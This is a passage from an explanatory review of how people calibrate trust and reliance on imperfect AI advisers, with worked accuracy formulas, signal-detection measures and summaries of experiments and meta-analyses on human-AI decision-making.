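# Calibrating trust in imperfect AI assistants: what an imperfect agent costs its user and how contextual information can offset it

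## Trust, reliance and contextual information

Trust calibration is the process of coming to trust an automated assistant as much as its abilities warrant. The idea comes from research on people who operate automated systems in industry and transport. Bonnie Muir argued in 1987 that people who supervise a machine have to learn to match their trust to its trustworthiness and use the machine accordingly. People now face the same problem when they work with an imperfect agent, meaning an AI system that advises or acts for a person and is sometimes wrong.

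*Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022), a survey, opens with the example of a parole hearing. An examiner must decide whether to release a prisoner, and an agent processes the prisoner's record and recommends approval or refusal. Suppose the agent is right in about nine cases out of ten, and it recommends refusal when the examiner leans towards parole. The agent's accuracy gives her some reason to defer to it, but she is legally responsible for the decision, and nothing on the screen indicates whether this particular recommendation is correct.

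A user can trust an assistant too little or too much, and Cancro and colleagues cite a real example of each. According to one analysis, if judges had agreed with an algorithm's predictions of which defendants would fail to appear in court, pre-trial detention would have fallen by 41.9% with no increase in crime. In the second example, operators of a Patriot missile battery trusted their system's recommendation and shot down a Royal Air Force jet.

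### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, the observable act of following the agent's advice or handing it a task. Lee and See connect the two using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to actions if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent the action. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

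People also rely on things they distrust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews in which students complained that AI systems hallucinate and are weak at mathematics, but used them heavily anyway, partly because nobody else is available at two in the morning. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) finds the same pattern among programmers, many of whom have adopted coding assistants whose accuracy they doubt. The paper criticises software researchers for treating the rate at which programmers accept generated code as a measure of trust.

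*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) measured trust and reliance separately while the quality of an automated aid's advice changed. Online participants judged whether blue or orange squares were in the majority in images that mixed them 51 to 49. The aid then gave its own answer, and participants could keep or change theirs. There were 300 trials in six blocks. For one group, the aid was right 50% of the time in the first block and improved by ten percentage points per block to 100%; for the other, it declined from 100% to 50%. Every ten trials, participants marked on a sliding scale how far they agreed that they could trust the system. Reliance was the share of initial disagreements with the aid in which participants switched to its answer.

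Reported trust did not differ between the groups or change as the aid got better or worse. Reliance changed modestly, rising by about two percentage points a block with the improving aid and falling by about three with the declining one. The interaction between group and block was clear (p < .001), but neither group's trend was significant alone. The analysis covered 80 of the 139 people recruited, because the experimenters dropped those whose unaided answers were close to guessing. An earlier experiment with a similar design found that trust fell in both groups, so the lack of change in trust may not be a stable result either.

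It is also unclear why reliance followed reliability if trust did not. One possible explanation is that participants switched more readily when they felt unsure of their first answer. An aid that is always right contradicts participants only when their first answer was wrong, and they probably felt unsure about those images. An aid that is right half the time will often contradict correct answers that participants felt fairly sure of. Switching would then rise and fall with reliability even if participants had formed no opinion of the aid.

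Trust still matters. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) examined delegation, which means handing a case to the agent before seeing what it will do. Participants with stronger beliefs in the AI's accuracy delegated substantially more, and so did those with more general trust in automation. Lee and See's claim that trust guides reliance but doesn't completely determine it still seems about right. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do.

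### Calibrated trust

Lee and See distinguish two ways reliance can go wrong, misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused a navigation system when they failed to intervene after it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Paper-mill operators showed disuse when they rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of using them. Both misuse and disuse depend partly on how well trust matches the automation's real capability. Lee and See describe this match with three terms.

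Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the automation's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. It is poor if a person has roughly the same middling trust in a system whether it performs terribly or excellently. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a person trusts one mode of an autopilot and doubts another. With high temporal specificity, a person's trust rises and falls as the situation changes what the system can do.

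Trust is fully calibrated only when it matches what the agent can do both overall and case by case. Suppose the parole agent is right in 95% of cases when the prisoner's file is complete and in 60% when documents are missing, and that four in five files are complete. Its overall accuracy is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. An examiner who trusts it at 88% in every case is well calibrated on average, but she trusts it somewhat too little on the complete files and far too much on the others.

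Lee and See therefore advise, "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, sets the same goal for newer systems. An intervention has to help users recognise when reliability is high or low and adapt their reliance, not just shift their average level of trust.

### Right and wrong advice, accepted and rejected

On a single case, the advice is right or wrong and the person accepts or rejects it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review the names that researchers give to the four outcomes:

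| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Even skilled people who are trying to win sometimes rely on AI too little or too much. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, paired 23 expert players with 16 AI agents in a question-answering competition and recorded 1,440 decisions on whether to adopt an agent's suggestion. The experts under-relied on correct suggestions, missing 3.9% of their opportunities, and over-relied on misleading ones at a rate of 1.7%. Both rates were low, and the mixed teams beat both the humans and the agents playing alone.

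The table does not separate reliance from coincidental agreement. An examiner who had already decided to grant parole and then sees "approve" has agreed with the agent but may not have relied on it. Ten of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis therefore use measures restricted to cases where the person's first answer conflicts with the advice. Simple counts of agreement are even worse because they omit whether the advice was right. Yet *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers have used such counts as evidence of both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, though the two concepts differ.

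Over-reliance is easily confused with automation bias, which *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes as deferring to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. Automation bias can produce errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. Its counterpart is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a system in favour of one's own judgement.

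These are tendencies in a person, whereas over-reliance describes an outcome. If the examiner follows a wrong recommendation with no evidence against it, she has over-relied by the table's definition, but it would be unfair to call her biased. Lee and See accept that relying on imperfect automation can be sensible even though some outcomes will be bad. If the agent is more accurate than she is, she does best by following it every time, unless she has some way to tell which recommendations are likely to be wrong.

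### The error boundary

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "error boundary" for the conditions that separate the cases an agent gets right from those it gets wrong. In the example above, she doesn't know this boundary, which missing documents roughly mark. The agent makes 12 errors in 100 cases, eight in the 20 incomplete files and four in the 80 complete ones.

An examiner who knows only that the agent is 88% accurate can estimate how many of its recommendations are wrong, but not which ones. If she also knows about the missing documents, she can concentrate on the 20 files that contain two thirds of the errors. She should not necessarily overrule the agent on those files, because it is still right in 60% of them and she may do no better unaided. Cancro and colleagues make the same point about an agent with a test accuracy of 99%. That figure does not help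 a user determine whether the present case is the one in a hundred that the agent gets wrong. It also does not establish that the case resembles those in the test, and if the case is different, the 99% may not apply.

Bansal and colleagues identify two properties of a boundary that affect how easily people learn it, parsimony and stochasticity, and one property of the task, dimensionality. A parsimonious boundary takes few conditions to state. If a boundary is stochastic, the agent errs on only some of the cases inside it, as with the incomplete files. Dimensionality is the number of features that describe each case, and more features give a person more places to look for the pattern.

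### Four kinds of contextual information

Contextual information is anything shown to the user beyond the bare recommendation that may help them judge the case or the agent. Researchers have not settled on one meaning for the phrase. Lee and See use "context" to mean the environment in which the automation operates, and also the user's personal history, organisation and culture. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, use "contextual information" for what they vary in a study of delegation. Cancro and colleagues prefer "meta-information", meaning information from the agent that gives context to its main output. Narrower terms such as "confidence" also vary in meaning. Cancro and colleagues point to two experiments on the effects of showing confidence, and they interpret one as using the word for past performance and the other for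 how closely the current case matched the training data.

It helps to sort contextual information by its subject. Some of it describes the situation the agent is judging. For the examiner, this would be the prisoner's file, with the missing documents marked. Lee and See recommended that designers show the situation in a way that helps operators classify it relative to what the automation can do, and said that hardly anyone had studied how to do this.

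Contextual information can also describe the agent's record, either as a single figure, such as an accuracy of 87%, or as a figure for a class of cases, such as how many times in ten the agent has been right on cases like this one. Only the second gives the user information about the error boundary.

Most of what Cancro and colleagues found in the literature consists of signs attached to one recommendation. Their survey divides meta-information into seven types by content, and five of these are clearly of this kind:

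- a confidence score, which is the agent's stated probability that this recommendation is right ("I am 67% confident about this assessment");
- an estimate of uncertainty, for instance the chance that the case is unlike anything in the training data;
- the inputs that most influenced the output, such as prior convictions and age;
- the change in an input that would have reversed the output, as when a defendant aged 29 instead of 26 would have received the opposite prediction;
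- a rationale, which gives a reason for the recommendation in words or rules.

The last three are forms of explanation. Of the other two types, historic performance is information about the agent's record. Case-based content, which shows the user the most similar past case and its outcome, falls between information about the record and information about a single recommendation.

Cancro and colleagues think trust calibration is hard because such signs have to warn the user about errors the agent has no indication of. A confidence score comes from the same system that made the mistake, and they advise treating even a high score as useless when the case lies far from the training data. Combining sources may help. The experiment in *Enhancing AI Use* found that users delegated more often and more effectively when they saw both the AI's certainty about each case and the outcomes of earlier cases,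 while either signal alone could be uninformative or even harmful.

The last kind of information is facts that the agent lacks. Suppose the examiner learns at the hearing that the prisoner now has a job offer and a room at his sister's house, and that neither is in the file. Such facts fall outside the seven types because the survey covers only information that originates with the agent. Cancro and colleagues acknowledge this limit and name several other factors that affect trust, including the task's risk, complexity and consequences. The omission is serious because a fact from outside the agent's data can expose an error that has no effect on the agent's confidence score or explanation. Such a fact can also do harm, since the examiner may give the sister's offer too much weight and overrule a correct recommendation.

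## What an imperfect agent costs its user

An imperfect agent leaves the examiner better off if, over many cases, its advice does more good than harm. The balance is simple to calculate for a decision with two options, such as granting or refusing parole.

### The cost in a two-option task

Let *p* be the agent's accuracy, *a* the share of its right recommendations that the user accepts, and *b* the share of its wrong recommendations that she accepts. She can reach the right answer by accepting a right recommendation, which happens in *p* × *a* of all cases. She can also reach it by rejecting a wrong one, because only the right option is then left. That happens in (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*) of all cases. Her final accuracy is therefore

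*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)

The agent's cost is the user's unaided accuracy (the share of cases she gets right without it) minus her final accuracy with it, so a negative cost is a gain. With three or more options, the formula overestimates final accuracy, because a user can reject a wrong recommendation and then pick another wrong answer.

In an invented example, an examiner decides 75% of cases correctly on her own, and a poor agent is right in 60%. She accepts 90% of its right recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 cases, she accepts 54 of the 60 right recommendations and rejects 16 of the 40 wrong ones, so she gets 70 right, five percentage points fewer than she would alone. If the screen marks the files with missing documents, and she then accepts 93% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones, she gets about 56 + 24 = 80 cases right. The agent is no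 more accurate than before, but she now does five points better with it than alone, mostly because she accepts eight fewer of its wrong recommendations.

It may seem odd that an agent can improve the decisions of someone who is right more often than it is. The explanation lies in the cases where the two disagree, because advice changes the outcome only if it contradicts the answer the user would have given anyway. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, build their formula for final accuracy on these disagreements. Let *h* be the user's unaided accuracy. Let *r* be the share of cases in which she switches to the agent's answer when it contradicts her and is right, and *w* the share in which she switches when it contradicts her and is wrong. If her mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, their formula can be rearranged as

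*h* + *p* × (1 − *h*) × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *h* × *w*

The middle term counts the mistakes the agent's advice corrects, and the last term counts the right answers the user gives up. In the invented example, marking the incomplete files raises *r* from 60% to 72% and cuts *w* from 47% to 20%.

If instead she can't tell good advice from bad, and switches at the same rate *s* whether the agent is right or wrong, the expression simplifies to *h* + *s* × (*p* − *h*). As she switches more often, her accuracy moves in a straight line from her own level to the agent's. An agent less accurate than she is can only harm her, so she should ignore it, but she should always follow one that is more accurate. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a study of AI advice in lie detection, uses the same threshold to predict how people should respond to learning an AI's accuracy. They should start switching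 only if they had believed the AI was less accurate than they are and learn that it is more accurate.

### The break-even point

Automation researchers have tried to find the reliability, or accuracy, below which an aid does more harm than good. In a 2007 synthesis of earlier experiments, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon put the break-even point near 70%. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, put it at 70–75% and say that people may make more errors with a less reliable aid than with none.

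A user could avoid this loss by ignoring a bad aid, but people don't reliably do so. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) summarises evidence that operators depend less on an aid as its reliability falls, but may still depend on it below the threshold. One reason, Zhang and colleagues note, is that people often rely on flawed automation to save their attention for other tasks, which may be sensible even if it makes them less accurate.

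Imperfect aids can worsen professionals' performance too. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft in simulated traffic. Zhang and colleagues cite this work as a case in which people performed worse with a poor aid than without one.

The 70% threshold varies with the user and the task. If a user switches indiscriminately, the break-even point is her own unaided accuracy, which might be 55% on one task and 95% on another. It is lower if she has some ability to judge the advice. *Beyond AI advice* reports that, across ten datasets, people switched to contradicting advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, the formula gives a break-even point of about 64% for someone who is 75% accurate alone, and about 84% for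 someone who is 90% accurate. These figures are only illustrative, because people would probably switch less often if they knew the agent was poor.

There is also some doubt about what the reliability figure measures. The US Federal Aviation Administration reports, in a technical note on software that predicts conflicts between aircraft, that the software's measured accuracy can be very high or very low depending on the method of analysis. The same aid may therefore score well above a 70% threshold by one method and well below it by another.

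### Average results across experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis expressed differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation, to compare tasks scored in different ways.

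People working with AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.74). By the definition of cost above, the average AI system in these experiments was a benefit. But the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). An organisation free to choose would therefore have scored higher, on average, by using only the person or only the AI, whichever was better. This shortfall doesn't show that AI assistance harms its users, though it is sometimes cited as proof that it does.

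Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that compared people using an AI against both people alone and the AI alone. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right in 55% of cases, the AI in 73%, and people with the AI in 69%. Using the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but always accepting its answer would have raised it by another four. When the same experimenters had people classify pictures of birds, people alone were right in 81% of cases, the AI again in 73%, and people with the AI in 90%.

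The same contrast held across the whole meta-analysis. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

That may be right, but part of the pattern would appear even if everyone judged advice equally well. If people in both tasks had switched at the rates of 34% and 20% from *Beyond AI advice*, the formula would give an accuracy of 63% on the hotel reviews, ten points below the AI, and 81% on the birds, level with the people alone. A user who keeps the final say and seldom changes her mind will stay near her own accuracy, which is a poor result only if the AI is much better than she is. Better judgement of the advice could plausibly explain why actual accuracy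 on the birds was higher, at 90%.

Neither confidence scores nor explanations made a significant difference to combined performance in the 2024 meta-analysis, but results varied enormously between experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that the typical study had one session, about 30 trials and no practice, and that participants never saw the right answers. Under those conditions, participants can't discover the agent's error boundary, however carefully they read its explanations.

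Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback on outcomes. In those conditions, the person and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), compared with −0.17 without feedback, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its advice, with *g* at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. The 0.30 figure is based on 24 results, and no study assigned feedback at random, so something else about those experiments may explain it. Berger, Burton and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

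Newer AI systems have not removed the shortfall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The negative figure comes from the 171 results, out of 1,955, for which the experimenters had also tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact values should be treated with some caution. Unlike in the 2024 analysis, people gained more over working alone when the AI explained itself, but other features of those experiments could account for this.

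### Time and lost trust

The accuracy formula counts only final answers, not what it took to reach them. Zhang and colleagues measured some of this in an experiment where 36 students sorted shapes into circles and ellipses as fast as they could. In separate sessions, the students worked with no aid, with an aid that was right 82% of the time, and with one that was right 50% of the time. Each aid had its own avatar, and the students received feedback after every trial.

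The students gave correct answers more slowly with the 50% aid than with no aid. They would have lost nothing by ignoring it, because with only two categories, an aid that is right half the time is no better than chance. The 82% aid did not make them significantly faster than no aid. With both aids, a wrong suggestion slowed them more than a right one, presumably because they had to resolve the contradiction.

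The delays in this task were fractions of a second, but an examiner who rereads a whole file to check a recommendation may spend an hour. If she would have read the file anyway, the agent has saved her no time. She saves time only by checking selectively, so marking the incomplete files could help her even if it didn't change her accuracy.

The formula also treats the acceptance rates as fixed, but a visible mistake can change them. According to research that Zhang and colleagues review, people often expect automation to be perfect, so an error lowers their estimate of its reliability by more than it should, and they may then reject advice that would have helped. An error on an easy case is especially damaging because the user is sure to notice it.

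Suppose an agent is 90% accurate and its user is 75% accurate on her own. When they disagree, she switches to its answer 60% of the time, without being able to tell when it is right, and so scores 84%. If she then sees the agent make a foolish mistake and starts switching only 20% of the time, her score drops to 78%, even though the agent is as accurate as before. Comparing her score with her unaided accuracy would not reveal this loss, because 78% is still better than 75%.

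### Discrimination and agreement

A user's accuracy can rise because she has become better at judging advice, or only because she agrees with the agent more often. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, distinguishes these two explanations. *Beyond AI advice* applies the theory by treating correct advice as the signal and accepting advice as reporting that a signal is present.

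Discrimination is how well a user tells right recommendations from wrong ones, apart from how often she agrees with the agent. Its usual measure is *d′* = *z*(*a*) − *z*(*b*), where *a* is the proportion of right recommendations she accepts and *b* is the proportion of wrong ones she accepts. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If she accepts right and wrong advice equally often, *d′* is zero. The response bias, *c* = −½ × [*z*(*a*) + *z*(*b*)], measures her general tendency to agree. It is negative if she mostly accepts advice and positive if she mostly rejects it.

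A hypothetical agent is right 75% of the time. A user accepts 80% of its right recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones, which gives a *d′* of 0.84 and a final accuracy of 72.5%. After a change to the interface, she accepts 90% of the right recommendations and 67% of the wrong ones. Her *d′* is still 0.84, but her accuracy rises to about 75.8%. It rises because three quarters of the agent's advice is right, so most of the additional recommendations she accepts are right. If the agent were right only half the time, the same change in her behaviour would lower her accuracy from 65% to 61.5%.

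If *a* and *b* cover all cases, coincidental agreement inflates *d′*. An examiner who is 75% accurate and never looks at the recommendations will still "accept" 75% of the right ones and 25% of the wrong ones, which gives a *d′* of 1.35. The switching rates *r* and *w* avoid this problem.

To measure these rates, an experimenter has to record a person's first answer before showing the advice. Raees and Papangelis call this a sequential protocol, and 20 of the 22 studies in their review used one. Four used a concurrent protocol, which shows the advice from the start, so there is no first answer to compare. A concurrent protocol is closer to how many people get AI advice at work. Committing to an answer first may make people more reluctant to change it, so switching rates from sequential studies may not carry over to ordinary use.

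The ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice* include over 41,000 judgements on matters such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and the risk of rearrest. People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. In 21% of all cases the AI was right and the person wrong, and people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of these. In 13% of all cases the person was right and the AI wrong, and people switched in 20% of these. So in every hundred cases, the advice corrected about seven mistakes, introduced two or three, and left another 14 uncorrected. The two switching rates correspond to a *d′* of roughly 0.4, with a clear bias towards rejecting advice.

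Which of these faults matters more depends on the task. In one of the datasets, from an experiment by Lai and Tan, people trying to detect deceptive hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone, and the AI was right 87% of the time. They would have done far better by agreeing with the AI more often, even if they got no better at judging its advice. In a dataset on the sentiment of book reviews, people scored 88% and the AI 84%. Changing how often they agreed would have helped little there, and only getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice could have produced a large gain.

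Berger, Analytis and colleagues also tested a scheme in which users don't have to judge the AI's advice. A person and the AI decide separately, and a second person who has not seen the advice settles any disagreement. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the advice, by 4.45 points on average. The tiebreakers agreed with the AI in 71% of the disagreements in which it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those in which it was wrong. Working alone, they tended to make the same mistakes as the AI. The scheme needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

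Some of the original experiments bear on contextual information because they compared no AI, AI advice, and AI advice with an explanation. Berger, Analytis and colleagues found no clear overall change in discrimination or response bias with explained advice. For instance, dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer were no more accurate with explained advice than with plain advice.

Raees and Papangelis found similarly mixed results in their review. Seven of the studies reported that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five reported that it made reliance worse, and six reported no explicit effect. Some of this disagreement may come from the measures, which Raees and Papangelis describe as fragmented. They quote a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly, but other researchers use the term for any correct final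 decision. Under that looser definition, an interface can appear to improve reliance just by making people agree with the AI more often, even if they get no better at recognizing incorrect advice.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) measures both faults on one scale. It defines reliance as the probability of following the AI's recommendation, and compares people's performance with the payoff a perfectly rational person would expect from the same task. It divides the shortfall into the loss from following the AI too much or too little overall and the loss from failing to distinguish cases where the AI should be followed from cases where it shouldn't. This helps in choosing a remedy, because telling an examiner to defer more often can reduce only the first loss.

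### An experiment with used-car prices

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which extra information raised accuracy without improving discrimination. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience buying or evaluating used cars, whether the asking prices in real advertisements were reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts had determined the correct answers. Each participant judged 16 cars with advice from the language model GPT-5.1.

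The experimenters queried the model three times about each car, once with only the photographs, once with only the technical details, and once with both. Participants received the answer based on both as advice. One group saw only this advice. Another also saw the separate assessments from the photographs and the details. A third group saw the advice with an explanation in words, and the last group saw all three assessments, each with an explanation.

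The two partial assessments agreed on half of the cars and conflicted on the other half. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the combined advice was right exactly 75% of the time in each half. Advice was therefore no more likely to be right when the assessments agreed, and any effect of agreement on participants came from how the advice looked.

| What participants saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct final decisions |
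|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Advice, separate assessments and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

Mishra and colleagues use "appropriate reliance" to mean the share of final decisions that were correct. It rose from 61.8% to 66.9% when participants had the most information. It was 63.1% with the separate assessments alone and 63.9% with the explanation alone. But the participants with the most information also rejected fewer of the wrong recommendations. They accepted more advice, both right and wrong, and made more correct decisions because most of it was right.

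Converting the rates in the table to *d′* gives 0.31 for the advice alone and 0.38 for the fullest display. If discrimination had stayed at 0.31 while acceptance of right advice rose as it did, accuracy would have reached about 66.3%. About 4.5 points of the 5.1-point gain in accuracy can therefore be attributed to greater agreement. Mishra and colleagues reached the same conclusion by plotting acceptance of right advice against rejection of wrong advice. The groups differed almost exactly as they would if people had simply agreed more often, whether the advice was right or wrong.

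When the separate assessments of a car agreed, showing them raised the acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut the rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the assessments conflicted, showing them made little difference. Participants apparently took matching assessments as confirmation, although both came from the same model and could share its errors. They did not take conflicting assessments as a warning. They were right not to in this experiment, because the advice was no less accurate when the assessments conflicted, but without feedback they could not have known this.

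The explanations look slightly better, since they raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while rejection of wrong advice fell only from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference well within chance. But these results don't establish that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because their effect on acceptance did not differ significantly between the two. Only a quarter of the trials had wrong recommendations, so the experiment had limited power to detect a change in how people handled them.

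All four groups would have scored 75% by accepting every recommendation. Mishra and colleagues did not include a group without AI advice, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the agent made its users more or less accurate. If people with this much experience of used cars can judge prices correctly 70% of the time alone, the agent made them less accurate even with the best display, but if they can manage only 55%, it helped them even with the plainest.

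### The two-by-two test

Adding a group without the agent would still leave open whether contextual information makes people better at using the agent or better at the task itself. For example, a file that marks missing documents could prompt the examiner to telephone the prison for them, and she would then decide better even without a recommendation. To separate these effects, an experimenter needs four groups: one with both the agent and the contextual information, one with only the agent, one with only the contextual information, and one with neither. Radiologists, for instance, could read scans with the patient's history, an AI's prediction, both, or neither. The figures below are invented.

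| | No contextual information | Contextual information |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 75% | 80% |
| Imperfect agent | 70% | 76% |

An experiment on whether contextual information offsets the harm from an imperfect agent needs a group that gets the information without the agent. Suppose people are 75% accurate with neither, 70% with the agent alone, 76% with both and 80% with the information alone. The information adds five points without the agent and six with it, so almost all of its value lies in improving people's own judgement. Even with the information, the agent lowers accuracy by four points, so people would do best with the information and no agent. An experimenter who left out the information-only group would see accuracy rise from 70% to 76% and could wrongly conclude that the information worked mainly by offsetting the agent's harm.

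The relevant quantity is the interaction, which is the benefit of the information with the agent minus its benefit without the agent. Here it is one percentage point. If the information had produced 76% alone and 80% with the agent, the interaction would have been nine points, which would be good reason to say that the information had helped people use the agent.

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) offer some theory for interpreting such results. They first ask how much better an ideal decision-maker, who knows exactly how every piece of information relates to the outcome, could do by looking at the individual case. This gain is the most that any display could contribute. They then ask how much of the gain people's own decisions already capture, and finally what causal effect the display has when real people see it.

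An explanation computed from the agent's inputs and its prediction provably adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who can already see both. It can help real people only by drawing their attention to something they had overlooked in the case. Facts that the agent never received, however, can add new information. Both explanations and such facts may make a person better at the task itself, so a comparison between two groups that both have the agent can't show that people have become better at using it.

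The test doesn't work for contextual information that makes no sense without the agent, such as how confident the agent is in its recommendation. Explanations are easier to show separately, and Lai and Tan showed some participants highlighted words from the hotel reviews without the AI's verdict. Even a large interaction leaves it unclear whether people got better at telling right advice from wrong or merely agreed more with a good agent, so the experimenter still has to report how often they accepted each kind of advice.

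Testing for an interaction also requires many participants. Mishra and colleagues calculated that their 240 people, in four groups, were enough to detect a difference of 3.7 points between one half of the sample and the other. An interaction would have to be twice as large, about 7.4 points, to be detected with the same probability.

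## Showing users the situation the agent is judging

An interface could show the parole examiner the file the agent used before showing her its recommendation. She could then form her own view of the case and compare it with the advice. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) tested this approach with a simulated Mars landing in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*. Participants worked with an agent that was always right or one that was right 60% of the time, and only some participants saw the conditions in which the probe would land.

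### Why seeing the inputs might help

Srivastava and colleagues describe decision-making with the well-known OODA loop: observe, orient, decide and act. Observing means collecting data, and orienting means working out what the data mean. An AI adviser commonly does both and then suggests a decision, which leaves the person only to approve or veto it. They argue that people over-rely on such advisers partly because they never get to form their own judgement. They draw on research into how people make hard decisions in real settings. This research suggests that a decision is often trivial once someone has put enough time and effort into understanding the situation, according to Srivastava and Feigh's (2022) conference slides, *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*.

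In their view, an explanation doesn't restore the missing step, because it comes with the recommendation and the user has to work backwards from the agent's answer to a situation she hasn't examined. Explanations are also hard to extract from large neural networks, and some popular methods give very different explanations after small changes to the input. Showing the user the agent's input avoids these problems because nobody has to look inside the agent. An organisation could do it with a system it has bought and can't modify.

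*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, sorts remedies for over-reliance into those that encourage users to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help users understand the AI and how reliable it is. Clearly, showing users the situation does the first. Srivastava and colleagues expect it to do the second as well, through what they call shared situation awareness.

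Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Team members share situation awareness when they have the same understanding of the information they all need for their goals. A user who sees the same conditions as the agent should be able to tell roughly what a competent agent would recommend. If the agent's recommendation surprises her, she has a reason to suspect a fault. Over time she might also learn the agent's limits, and so build a more accurate mental model of what it does and when it fails.

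Srivastava and colleagues measured shared situation awareness by how often the participant and the agent separately reached the same answer, a measure they admit is crude. If the agent is always right, this measure equals the participant's accuracy. If the agent is right 60% of the time, they treat 60% agreement as ideal, because a perfect judge would agree with every right answer and no wrong one. But a participant who agreed with 60% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones would get the same score, and in a two-option task would be correct in only 52% of cases.

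### The Mars landing task

Participants played the commander of a spacecraft in orbit around Mars who has to decide whether to land a probe. In the fullest version, each trial had five steps:

1. The participant viewed three screens, which showed the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere.
2. She judged whether these conditions were risky or safe, and then saw the agent's judgement of them.
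3. She viewed six charts of a landing trajectory generated by the agent. They covered speed at each altitude, heating rate, heat load, acceleration, the path over the ground and confidence in the landing, with shading to mark safe, risky and dangerous values.
4. She decided whether to execute the landing or abort it.
5. She saw the agent's recommendation and made a final decision.

Participants without contextual information started at the third step. The experimenters had fixed all the agent's responses in advance, so it was not a working AI system.

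The study had two phases, each with 90 people recruited online. They needed no relevant experience. In each phase, 30 people saw no contextual information, 30 viewed the three screens, and 30 viewed them and answered a question about each, such as which satellite was closest to Mars. Half of each set of 30 only looked at the six charts, while the other half also marked every chart as good, bad or maybe. This made six groups of 15. Everyone watched training videos, completed six practice rounds and had to reach a set standard before starting the ten trials that counted. There was no time limit.

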